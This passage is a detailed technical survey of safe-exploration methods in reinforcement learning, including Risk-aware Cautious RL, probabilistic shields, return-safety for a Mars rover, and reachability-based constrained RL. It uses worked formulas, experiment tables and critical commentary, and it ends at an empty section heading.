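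## Assuming the safest later actions over a fixed horizon

In Risk-aware Cautious RL, the agent computes at every step which later actions look safest on the evidence so far. It then estimates the risk of each available action as if those later actions would follow, instead of assuming a fixed fallback policy. The assumed actions cover only the next $m$ steps. The agent ignores reward when choosing them, so finding a more rewarding way to behave does not change the estimate. Mitta and colleagues presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2024, with the proofs in an extended version from 2023.

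### A forerunner that assumed the worst

Three of the same researchers, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, had earlier tried the opposite assumption in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020). They compare safe exploration to learning to fly a helicopter, where a novice lifts off slightly, lands at once, and ventures further only as the controls become familiar. Their agent has two learners. One uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. The other estimates risk and limits which actions the first can choose. The agent can identify unsafe states only within a fixed number of steps of its position.

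The second learner rates an action by the highest probability of entering an unsafe state under any choice of later actions. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this "pessimistic and conservative", and it differs greatly from best-case risk. Take an agent two cells away from an unsafe cell on a slippery grid. It can move in four directions or stay. Its action has the intended result 96% of the time, and each of the other four results 1% of the time. If the agent tries to move one cell closer to the danger and then tries to step back, the risk over the two steps is $0.96\times0.01=0.0096$. If it tries to enter the unsafe cell on the second step instead, the risk is $0.96\times0.96\approx0.92$.

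The worst-case assumption gives even ordinary moves near danger a very high risk, so the agent has few actions to choose from unless the threshold is high. Hasanbeig and colleagues blocked actions with an estimated risk of 0.82 or more. They chose this value to be close to 0.85, the probability that a move succeeded on their grid, and advise a more cautious threshold when the environment is unknown. The agent becomes less cautious with experience. On its first visit to a state, it looks as far ahead as it can see and may take only the action with the lowest risk. With more visits, the risk horizon shrinks to one step and the agent may take any action below the threshold.

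In 500 episodes on the slippery grid, the cautious agent never entered an unsafe state, while Q-learning alone did so in 36% of episodes. This result is less impressive because the threshold was set with knowledge of how slippery the grid was. In a Pacman game with several ghosts, the failure rate over 20,000 episodes was 11% with the risk learner and 53% without it. Q-learning alone reportedly needed 80,000 episodes for its first win at Pacman, which is inconsistent with its reported success rate of 47%.

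This method estimates each transition probability as a single number and ignores how much evidence supports it. When the agent first tries an action in a state, the update sets the probability of the observed outcome to 1, so a dangerous action can look perfectly safe if it happens to cause no harm that time.

### The policy that looks safest

Risk-aware Cautious RL changes both the assumption about later actions and the treatment of uncertainty. It applies the recursion for best-case risk $m$ times, with the agent's current mean estimates $\bar p(s'\mid s,a)$ in place of the true transition probabilities:

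$$\bar\rho_{n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar\rho_n(s'),\qquad \bar\rho_{n+1}(s)=\min_a\bar\rho_{n+1}(s,a).$$

The result, $\bar\rho_m(s,a)$, is the agent's risk estimate. The horizon $m$ must not exceed the distance the agent can see, because with a longer horizon the calculation would count unseen dangers as safe.

The minimum selects the actions that *look* safest, which may not be the safest. Mitta and colleagues define the true risk $\rho_m(s,a)$ to match: it uses the true transition probabilities but keeps the later actions that the agent's estimates select. If the agent wrongly rates a dangerous escape route as the best one, $\rho_m$ is the real danger of that route, and it can be well above the true best-case risk. (Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to make the estimated risk too low.)

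The 2023 paper returns to the helicopter example to justify its assumption. A trainee pilot takes a small risk and then goes straight back to what feels safest, so the danger of the small risk is the danger of taking it and then retreating. The analogy only partly fits the paper's agent, which keeps choosing by reward after a risky action and retreats to the lowest-risk actions only if no other action passes its test.

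### Counting transitions

For every action in every state, the agent keeps a count $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$. The designer chooses the initial counts, which are called the prior. Whenever the agent takes the action, it adds 1 to the count of the state it reaches. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With $\alpha_0$ for the total count, the transition probabilities $p_j$ have

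$$\bar p_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(p_j)=\frac{\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)}{\alpha_0+1},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(p_j,p_k)=-\frac{\bar p_j\,\bar p_k}{\alpha_0+1}\quad(j\neq k).$$

Counts of 1 out of 5 and 20 out of 100 both give a mean of 0.2. But the variance is 0.027 for the first and 0.0016 for the second, so the agent can distinguish a guess from a well-supported estimate.

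Each pair of state and action has its own counts, so an agent that has slipped a hundred times in one cell has learned nothing about slipping in the next, even if the floor is the same. The prior matters a great deal because the agent has no other information about cells it has not yet tried.

The agent also needs a variance for the risk itself. Written out, the risk over $m$ steps is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, with a product for each path that leads to an unsafe state. Mitta and colleagues approximate this polynomial by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion around the means. Let $D^{ib}_j$ be the derivative of the risk with respect to the probability that action $b$ in state $i$ leads to state $j$. The approximate variance is then

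$$\bar V_m(s,a)=\sum_{i,b}\sum_{j,k}D^{ib}_j\,D^{ib}_k\,\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(p^{ib}_j,p^{ib}_k\right).$$

The variance has no covariance terms between different state-action pairs because each pair has its own counts. The derivatives are large for dangerous next states on likely paths, so uncertainty about a state that the assumed policy rarely reaches adds little to the variance.

### From a mean to a cautious bound

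For any quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of exceeding $\mu+\lambda$ to at most $V/(V+\lambda^2)$. Setting this limit to $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence the agent requires, and solving for $\lambda$ gives the bound

$$\Phi=\bar\rho_m(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}\,\bar V_m(s,a)}.$$

According to the agent's estimates, the risk is at most $\Phi$ with probability at least $C$. At $C=0.9$, the square-root term equals three standard deviations. The inequality is exact, but over longer horizons its mean and variance are approximations, so the bound is approximate too.

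A one-step case shows how much the prior affects this bound. Suppose the agent on the slippery grid stands beside one unsafe cell and moves away from it. The risk is the probability that the agent slips into the unsafe cell, and its true value is 0.01. Mitta and colleagues used three priors, which differ in the initial count for an action's intended result and give every other result a count of 1. The table gives the values before the agent observes anything. The last column, computed here directly from the Dirichlet distribution, is the level that the risk stays below with probability exactly 0.9.

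| Prior | Count for the intended result | Mean risk | Cantelli bound at $C=0.9$ | Exact 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 (uninformative) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Prior 2 (weakly informative) | 12 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Prior 3 (highly informative) | 96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For Prior 2, for example, the total count is 16, so the mean is $1/16=0.0625$ and the variance is $0.0625\times0.9375/17\approx0.0034$. The standard deviation is about 0.059, and the mean plus three standard deviations is 0.24. Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, so the bound is well above the exact level and makes the agent more cautious than 90% confidence would require.

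### Which actions the agent may take

The agent allows every action whose bound $\Phi$ is at most the risk threshold. It chooses among these at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from Q-learning and $T$ is a temperature that sets how often it tries actions with lower values. If no action meets the threshold, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes an action with the lowest mean risk. Safety mode ignores the variance, so the agent may choose a poorly known action over a well-tested one with a slightly higher mean.

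The required confidence $C$ falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state. At $C=0.5$ the safety margin is one standard deviation, and at $C=0$ there is no margin, so the agent compares only the mean with the threshold. This lets the agent try actions that it would have rejected at first. But $C$ depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action, so an agent that has often passed through a cell drops its safety margin even for an action it has never tried there.

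### What the convergence theorem covers

Mitta and colleagues prove that if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, the estimate's error $\bar\rho_m-\rho_m$ shrinks to zero. The error divided by $\sqrt{\bar V_m}$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $\sqrt{\bar V_m}$ gives the typical size of the error as it shrinks.

The proof assumes that the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state. The observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and become normally distributed. The risk is a smooth function of these probabilities, so by the delta method its error behaves the same way. The influence of the prior shrinks faster, like $1/n$, so it eventually becomes negligible. The proof does not cover risks of exactly 0 or 1. It also treats the risk as one fixed polynomial,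 although the polynomial changes whenever new data change which later actions look safest.

The theorem requires infinitely many visits, so the agent must keep trying every action, but the method is meant to make it avoid risky ones. If an action's mean risk starts above the threshold, the agent will normally not take it. The action's counts then stay at the prior, and the estimate never improves, however wrong it is. Mitta and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants a guarantee of safety must accept that the agent may not be able to explore every state. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of failures during training.

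### The slippery bridge

The main experiment, BridgeCross, uses a 20-by-20 grid with the slipping probabilities described above. The agent starts in one corner and has to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells to earn a reward of 1. The shortest route takes 22 steps. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe cell or has taken 400 steps. The agent can see two steps ahead, which is also the risk horizon. A second version adds diagonal moves, giving the agent nine actions. The table gives averages over ten agents.

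| Method | Risk threshold | Episodes | Crossings / failures, five actions | Crossings / failures, nine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 / 54.2 | 299.1 / 173.4 |
| Prior 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 / 417.9 | 348.9 / 523.2 |
| Prior 2 | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 / 32.1 | 444.7 / 38.9 |
| Prior 2 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 / 0.5 | 17.6 / 14.5 |
| Prior 3 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 / 14.4 | 391.7 / 15.4 |
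| Prior 3 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 / 1.1 | 430.0 / 2.2 |
| Q-learning alone | none | 1,500 | 414.6 / 990.5 | 367.9 / 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning alone failed in about two thirds of its episodes, and every version of the cautious method failed less often. Caution also sped up learning in most settings. Except for Prior 1 at the strict threshold, the cautious agents found a nearly optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes, while Q-learning needed 300 to 1,500 and found one only about half the time. Mitta and colleagues explain that Q-learning's early episodes usually ended in an unsafe cell long before the agent reached the bridge.

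At a threshold of 0.01, the agent with the accurate Prior 3 failed 14.4 times in 500 episodes, while the agent with Prior 2 failed only 0.5 times because Prior 2 overestimates the chance of slipping. With Prior 3, the move from two cells away from danger to one cell away has a mean two-step risk of 0.0096, which is correct and just under the threshold, so the agent may make the move once its safety margin has faded. With Prior 2, a move succeeds with a mean probability of only $12/16=0.75$, and the chance of slipping into danger afterwards is 0.0625. The estimated risk is therefore $0.75\times0.0625\approx0.047$, which is above the threshold, so the agent avoids the move.

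The agents' routes fit this explanation. Agents with Prior 3 regularly passed through a cell right beside an unsafe one, while those with Prior 2 usually went one cell further before turning towards the bridge. With Prior 3, the agent correctly computed that each such step met the limit, but it took many of them, and the small risks added up to a failure in nearly 3% of episodes. A stricter threshold was the better remedy. With the threshold at 0.0033, Prior 3 led to 1.1 failures, about as few as Prior 2, and the agent crossed the bridge more often and learned the route in half the time.

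Prior 2's success was also fragile. When the agent could move diagonally, the same prior and threshold led to 17.6 crossings and 14.5 failures. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have been too strict. Diagonal slips probably contributed, because they expose an agent next to a straight edge to three unsafe cells instead of one. With the same initial counts, the mean chance of slipping over the edge is then $3/20$, or 15%, so far more actions look unacceptable.

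These results are better evidence for the value of prior knowledge than for learning risk from scratch. With five actions, the means of Prior 3 are the true transition probabilities, which a real robot would not know. The uninformative Prior 1 is a fairer test, and the agent still failed in 11% of episodes at the better threshold for that prior. The experiment compared the agent only with Q-learning, which makes no attempt to be safe during training, so it cannot show whether assuming the safest later actions works better than using a fallback or a safety critic.

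### How caution can lock an agent into one action

Prior 1 gave its worst results at the strict threshold. In the first 500 episodes, the agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times on average, and after 1,500 episodes most still had no good route. They also failed in 28% of episodes, compared with 11% at the looser threshold of 0.33.

With Prior 1, an agent next to one unsafe cell starts with a mean one-step risk of $1/5=0.2$ for every action. None meets a threshold of 0.01, so the agent goes into safety mode, where all five actions tie and it picks one at random. Suppose it picks "stay" and remains in place. The total count for staying rises from 5 to 6, and the mean risk of staying falls to $1/6\approx0.17$. Staying now has the lowest mean risk, so the agent picks it again, which lowers the estimate further. The agent never tries the other four actions, so their estimates remain at 0.2.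 After 95 uneventful stays, the mean risk of staying reaches 0.01, and staying becomes the only action that meets the threshold.

Mitta and colleagues saw this on the grid. One agent visited a single cell far more often than any other, because it chose to stay there on its first visit and repeated that choice until it slipped out. It kept taking the first action that had not gone badly, whether or not a safer one was available, so it was not avoiding danger in any useful sense.

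*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar effect in a different method. Its safety filter is given the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities as the agent explores, keeping an interval for each one rather than a mean and a variance. A "robust" filter calculates risk by assuming the safest later actions but the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust filter blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one allows it.

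The researchers ran each setting 100 times. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another, the robust filters did not always lead to safer final policies than the optimistic ones. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected data along it, which narrowed the intervals there. Unexplored routes kept their wide intervals, so the filter rated them as more dangerous and kept the agent on its known route, even where a safer one might exist. Such a filter does not distinguish actions that experience has shown to be dangerous from actions with little data.

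Their remedy is to let the agent bypass the filter in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This lets the agent improve its estimates for untried actions, but it sometimes takes an action that the filter would have blocked for good reason. Risk-aware Cautious RL has no such rule. Its agent can leave a locked state by slipping, or after a bad outcome raises the favoured action's estimated risk above that of the others.

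### Pacman

Mitta and colleagues also tested whether looking further ahead helps. In their Pacman game, the agent must collect two pieces of food in a maze while a ghost chases it. The ghost takes the best pursuing move 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The agent started with the uninformative prior and a threshold of 0.33. Training stopped once the agent had won more than 75% of its episodes so far, or after 1,500 episodes.

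| Method | Wins | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk horizon of 2 steps | 234 | 77 | 311 |
| Risk horizon of 3 steps | 207 | 68 | 275 |
| Q-learning alone | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Every episode ended in a win or a failure, and training stopped as soon as wins passed 75%, so both cautious agents had to finish with a failure rate just under 25%. Their failure rates therefore can't be used to compare the horizons. The only informative difference is that the agent with the longer horizon reached the 75% threshold 36 episodes sooner, and this could easily be chance because each setting had a single agent.

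Even if the difference is real, foresight may not be the cause. Mitta and colleagues note that a longer horizon generally raises the risk estimates, so more actions exceed the threshold. A stricter threshold at the old horizon might have had the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require adjusting the threshold so that both agents block about the same share of actions. The comparison with Q-learning is much clearer, since Q-learning never won a game.

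### Judging an action against the safest one

Probabilistic shields also assume the safest later actions, but they use the resulting risk differently. Jansen and colleagues object to a fixed threshold because, in some states, every action is dangerous. A fixed limit would then leave the agent with nothing to do. Their shield instead allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$k\,\rho^{\min}(s,a)\le\min_{a'}\rho^{\min}(s,a'),$$

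where $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $k=1$, only the safest actions pass, and at $k=0$ they all do. At $k=0.5$, an action may have up to twice the risk of the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the shield needs no separate safety mode.

This rule can be stricter or looser than a threshold, depending on the state. The table compares it with two rules that use a threshold of 0.05, in invented cases where the agent has a safest action and a riskier one. When no action meets the threshold, Risk-aware Cautious RL, shown here without its safety margin, allows only the safest action. In that case, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* also allows actions whose risk is within a small distance, here 0.01, of the safest action's risk.

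| Risk of the safest action | Risk of the other action | Shield with $k=0.5$ | Risk-aware Cautious RL | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| 0.04 | 0.07 | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 0.40 | 0.405 | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The last row is the most worrying for a rule based on ratios. The shield lets an agent already in serious danger add another 30 percentage points of risk, but blocks even a tiny risk when the agent could be perfectly safe. At the cliff edge, leaving has a risk of 0.01 and staying once has a risk of 0.0199, so the shield permits every stay if $k$ is at most about 0.502 and no stays if $k$ is higher.

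The shield never removes the safest action, so it does not change any state's best-case risk, as Jansen and colleagues prove. The risk estimates used to build the shield therefore stay correct when it is applied, and the circular dependence does not return. This argument does not fully carry over to Risk-aware Cautious RL, where the action with the lowest mean risk can fail the test because its variance is large, while an action whose risk is known more precisely passes. The risk estimate is then based on a later action that the agent's own rule would block.

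Even correct best-case risk estimates do not make the agent safe. Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices may cause a violation with high probability, even though the shield allowed each one. They consider assuming the worst later actions instead, as Hasanbeig and colleagues did, which would give a guarantee regardless of what the agent does next. But they warn that such a shield may restrict the agent too much, and that a fixed limit could leave some states with no permitted action.

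In their experiments, the shield used a horizon of ten steps. They chose a short horizon partly because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1, which would make all actions look equally bad, and partly because errors in a learned model add up over time. They first learned how ghosts move in small Pacman mazes, then used this model to compute risks in larger ones. They left the food out of the risk calculation because it affects only reward, which cut one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The calculation for the largest maze still took about six hours.

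With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent. In a warehouse task, where a forklift must avoid other forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

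These gains required a model of the other agents' behaviour before training began. Risk-aware Cautious RL needs only a prior and the ability to observe nearby dangers, and learns the rest from its own experience. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its shield from a fixed set of recorded data. Its test assumes the least favourable probabilities that the data allow and the safest later actions. It also leaves out the risk the agent has already taken.

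A designer who knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety can get a stricter guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes an upper bound on risk, then uses it to build an altered decision problem. An agent trained on this problem provably meets the safety limit, and its total reward can come close to the best possible. The altered problem has more states and actions, so the agent may take longer to learn.

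## Asking whether any safe continuation exists

Risk-aware Cautious RL and probabilistic shields compute the probability of failure after an action, often over a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible. If the horizon is unlimited and no risk is acceptable, the test simplifies to whether the agent could stay safe forever after taking the action. The answer depends only on the environment and the agent's abilities, so it doesn't change when the learner updates its policy.

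### Being able to return

An early version of this idea treats safety as the ability to return home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that ordinary exploration methods assume the environment is "ergodic", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The assumption fails for a skier who enters a valley with no lift, or for a helicopter that has crashed.

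In their definition, the agent leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$, but it has a belief $\beta$, which is a probability distribution over the values they might have. With $\delta$ as the risk threshold, the exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

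$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r)\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The exploration policy never has to go home itself. It only has to leave a way back.

The same return policy has to work across the agent's whole belief. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely maps, where the way home goes through different states on each map. Both maps have a way back, but the agent is not safe because it does not know which one to take.

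Enforcing this constraint exactly is NP-hard. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a map. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three conditions holds, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. On the map, each clause is a stretch of road with three parallel paths, one for each condition, and a path is open only if its condition holds. The agent can travel from home to the far end, but has to come back through every stretch. It has a chance of returning only if some assignment opens a path in every stretch, so deciding whether the trip is safe also solves the 3SAT problem. This is hard because one variable can open paths in several stretches, so the planner cannot check each stretch separately.

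Using average transition probabilities simplifies planning but can make the estimated chance of return badly wrong. Suppose that a path home is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked, so the agent's true chance of getting home is 0.8. A planner that uses only the average treats each attempt as a new 80% chance, so it computes that the agent will eventually get through with probability 1.

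Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averages but subtract a correction for uncertainty. Let $\bar p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the average probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Each action then adds

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a))\big]$$

to the planner's estimate of the return probability. The correction is zero for an action whose probabilities are known and negative for any other. They prove that the corrected estimate is never above the true value. For the uncertain path, $\sigma=-2\times0.8\times0.2=-0.32$, and the estimate $v$ satisfies $v=-0.32+0.8+0.2v$, which gives $v=0.6$. The planner therefore assumes a 40% chance of being trapped when the true chance is 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel saw the same overestimate, by a factor of two, in one of their grid worlds.

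The corrected problem splits into two steps. The planner first finds the return policy with the highest estimated chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that gains the most reward and information while meeting the limit. This second step is a constrained Markov decision process that a linear program can solve. The first step does not involve the exploration policy, so no circular dependence arises. However, the planner may reject some exploration policies that are safe.

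They tested the method on a simulated rover, using elevation data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table gives the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain, after 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
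|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much as it did. A rover with a requirement of 0.98 calculated from the averages alone did no better than the one without a requirement. The Mars evidence covers a single area, but safety constraints also increased the explored share of randomly generated grid worlds.

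The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a long mission. In the procedure Moldovan and Abbeel list, the planner replans after every step and takes the rover's current position as the new home, so the rover gets a new 2% risk allowance each time and nothing limits the total. Requiring certainty would solve this, but it left the rover unable to explore the Martian terrain.

### The largest set in which an agent can stay safe

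A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if, in every state of the set, the agent has an action whose possible next states are all in the set. Where certainty is possible, the states from which the agent can stay safe form the maximum feasible region, which is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no unsafe states. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls this region the viability kernel, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the maximal controlled-invariant safe set.

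In a small finite system, a planner can find this region by elimination. It starts with all the states that are not unsafe and removes each one in which every action might lead out of the remaining set. It repeats this until no more states need to be removed.

No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the maximum feasible region. Oh and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If some policy were certain to keep the agent safe from such a state, the states from which that policy is safe would form a controlled-invariant set. Adding them to the maximum feasible region would produce a larger one, which is impossible because the region is already the largest.

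Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple test system in which an object moves along a line, and both its position $x$ and its velocity $v$ must stay between −5 and 5. The agent can accelerate or brake the object at a rate of at most 0.5. Stopping from velocity $v$ therefore takes a distance of at least $v^2/(2\times0.5)=v^2$, so an object moving towards the upper limit can stay safe only if $x+v^2\le5$. At position 0 with a velocity of 2, it can stop at position 4. With a velocity of 3, it still satisfies both constraints, but it cannot stop before position 9, which is past the limit.

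Looking a few steps ahead may not reveal such a state in time. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues show this using a car that plans five steps ahead, with no special condition on where each plan ends. By the time the danger appears in its plans, even the hardest braking cannot prevent a violation.

### Measuring the worst moment ahead

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing the maximum feasible region. Let $h(s)$ measure how far state $s$ exceeds the safety limit, with negative values for states inside it. In the example above, $h$ is the larger of $|x|$ and $|v|$, minus 5. For a system without randomness, the safety value of a state under policy $\pi$ is the worst value of $h$ on the way:

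$$W^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\qquad W^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}W^{\pi}(s).$$

If $W^{\pi}(s)\le0$, policy $\pi$ never violates the constraint from $s$. If $W^{*}(s)\le0$, at least one policy never violates it from $s$, so $s$ belongs to the maximum feasible region. At position 0, $W^{*}$ is −1 when the velocity is 2, and it is 4 when the velocity is 3. If the agent never brakes, the violation grows without limit in both cases.

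These two functions satisfy recursive equations much like those for current-policy risk and best-case risk. With $s'$ as the next state,

$$W^{\pi}(s)=\max\{h(s),\,W^{\pi}(s')\},\qquad W^{*}(s)=\max\{h(s),\,\min_a W^{*}(s')\}.$$

The maximum keeps the worst moment of the run, and the minimum over actions again selects the best continuation. (Some papers define $h$ with the opposite sign, which swaps every minimum and maximum.) Yu and colleagues credit Fisac and co-authors' 2019 work with introducing the second equation to reinforcement learning.

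A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected total cost, such as the one in Constrained Policy Optimization, and still commit a brief but serious violation. Yu and colleagues point out that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a safe average distance doesn't prevent a crash. The safety value depends on the worst moment instead of an average.

As with risk over an unlimited horizon, these equations have false solutions. If $W$ is the same number in every state and this number is at least as high as the highest $h$, the equation for $W^*$ holds, even though every state then looks unsafe. Discounting removes the false solutions. The discounted equation is

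$$W(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,\min_a W(s')\}.$$

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* that a more general version of this update is a contraction and that its solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

For any smaller $\gamma$, the discounted value can miss a distant violation. Suppose $h$ is −1 until an unavoidable violation $n$ steps away and 1 from then on. The discounted value is then $-1+2\gamma^{n}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is negative if the violation is 69 or more steps away, so the agent would treat the state as safe even though it cannot avoid the violation.

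Engineers have traditionally computed the safety value on a grid of states, but Oh and colleagues note that this is impractical with more than six continuous state variables. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a learner can instead estimate the value online with updates of this kind. A neural network can then replace the grid.

### One policy for reward and safety

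An agent that always takes the action with the lowest $W^*$ is as safe as possible but ignores reward. Yu and colleagues note that the agent needs to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible region and can pursue its task inside it. Their method, Reachability Constrained RL, trains one policy both to stay safe and to pursue the task.

From every starting state in the maximum feasible region, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its safety value $W^{\pi}(s)\le0$. From any other state a violation is inevitable, so the policy should minimize the violation. The learner estimates the safety value of its current policy, which contains no minimum over actions, but the constraint requires that policy to be safe wherever any policy could be. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover the maximum feasible region, a policy that meets this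 constraint has that region as its own feasible region. This guarantee depends on training finding such a policy.

The learner does not know beforehand which states are feasible. It gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$, a price on violations that a neural network predicts, and looks for a policy that maximises the average of

$$V^{\pi}(s)-\lambda(s)\,W^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward. The multipliers rise wherever $W^{\pi}(s)$ is positive. In a feasible state, a high enough price makes the policy safe and the multiplier settles. In an infeasible state, $W^{\pi}$ stays positive and the multiplier climbs until it reaches a cap, at which point reward hardly matters there.

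The policy, its safety value and the multipliers all depend on one another, as in other primal-dual methods. Yu and colleagues handle this by updating them at different speeds. The value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers most slowly, so the slower parts stay nearly fixed while the faster ones adjust. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum for finite systems, under further conditions on smoothness and learning rates.

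In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the learner's feasible region for the object on a line closely matched a numerical solution. A simulated quadrotor then had to follow a circle that lay partly outside its permitted range of heights. The final policy followed the circle accurately inside the permitted range and never left that range. A method based on a hand-designed barrier function was equally safe but only flew back and forth horizontally, because its feasible region was too small. Two methods that penalised violations earned more reward by leaving the permitted range. The results are averages over five training runs.

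These results are for the trained policy. Early in training, the method violated the constraint more often than some competing methods because it explores up to the boundary of the feasible region. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for an agent that learns on a real machine.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises further objections. Reachability Constrained RL applies only to deterministic systems and policies, and it does not ensure that an agent outside the feasible region returns to it when it can. The safety value is a weak learning signal, because an improvement that leaves the worst moment unchanged does not change the estimate for earlier states. When outcomes are random, a yes-or-no definition of feasibility can exclude most states, because even the best policy may have a small chance of failure there.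 Such a definition puts the cliff edge in the same class as a state from which a fall is certain.

### A separate safety policy against the worst disturbances

Li and colleagues train separate policies for safety and reward, in a scheme they call dual policy iteration. They train the safety policy to stay as far from a violation as possible, regardless of reward. They train the task policy to earn reward while staying in states from which the safety policy can avoid a violation.

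They also add disturbances, such as gusts of wind. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and an imagined opponent chooses a disturbance $w$ within fixed bounds. With the sign of $h$ as above, the best achievable safety value satisfies

$$Q(s,a,w)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}\max_{w'}Q(s',a',w')\Big\}.$$

The equation assumes the best later actions and the worst later disturbances. The region it defines is never larger than the region computed without disturbances, but the agent can stay inside it whatever disturbances occur.

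One round of the method works as follows.

1. Compute the safety value of the current safety policy against the worst disturbances.
2. In each state, change the safety policy to the action with the best safety value. Repeat both steps a chosen number of times.
3. Compute the expected reward of the task policy.
4. Inside the region that the safety policy can protect, improve the task policy using only actions after which the safety policy could still take over. Outside the region, copy the safety policy.

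The task policy has no influence on the first two steps, so improving its reward cannot make the safety estimate wrong. The improved fallbacks of Wagener and colleagues have the same one-way dependence. As in feasible policy iteration, the protected region never shrinks. Li and colleagues prove that, for finite, deterministic systems, the safety policy converges to the safest possible policy and the task policy converges to the best one within the maximum region.

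Li and colleagues warn against finishing the safety policy's training before starting on the task policy when learning with neural networks. This order is possible in theory, but the safety estimate would then come from different states from the ones the task policy visits.

They tested a neural-network version on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs each. Only this method and a simpler variant of it stayed safe in all the tests. Reachability Constrained RL and a standard Lagrangian method were safe without disturbances but failed with them. The comparison favours the new method because the disturbances came from opponents it had trained against, while those two methods had trained without opponents. More surprisingly, the new method also earned more reward than both of them when there were no disturbances.

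### When a large penalty is enough

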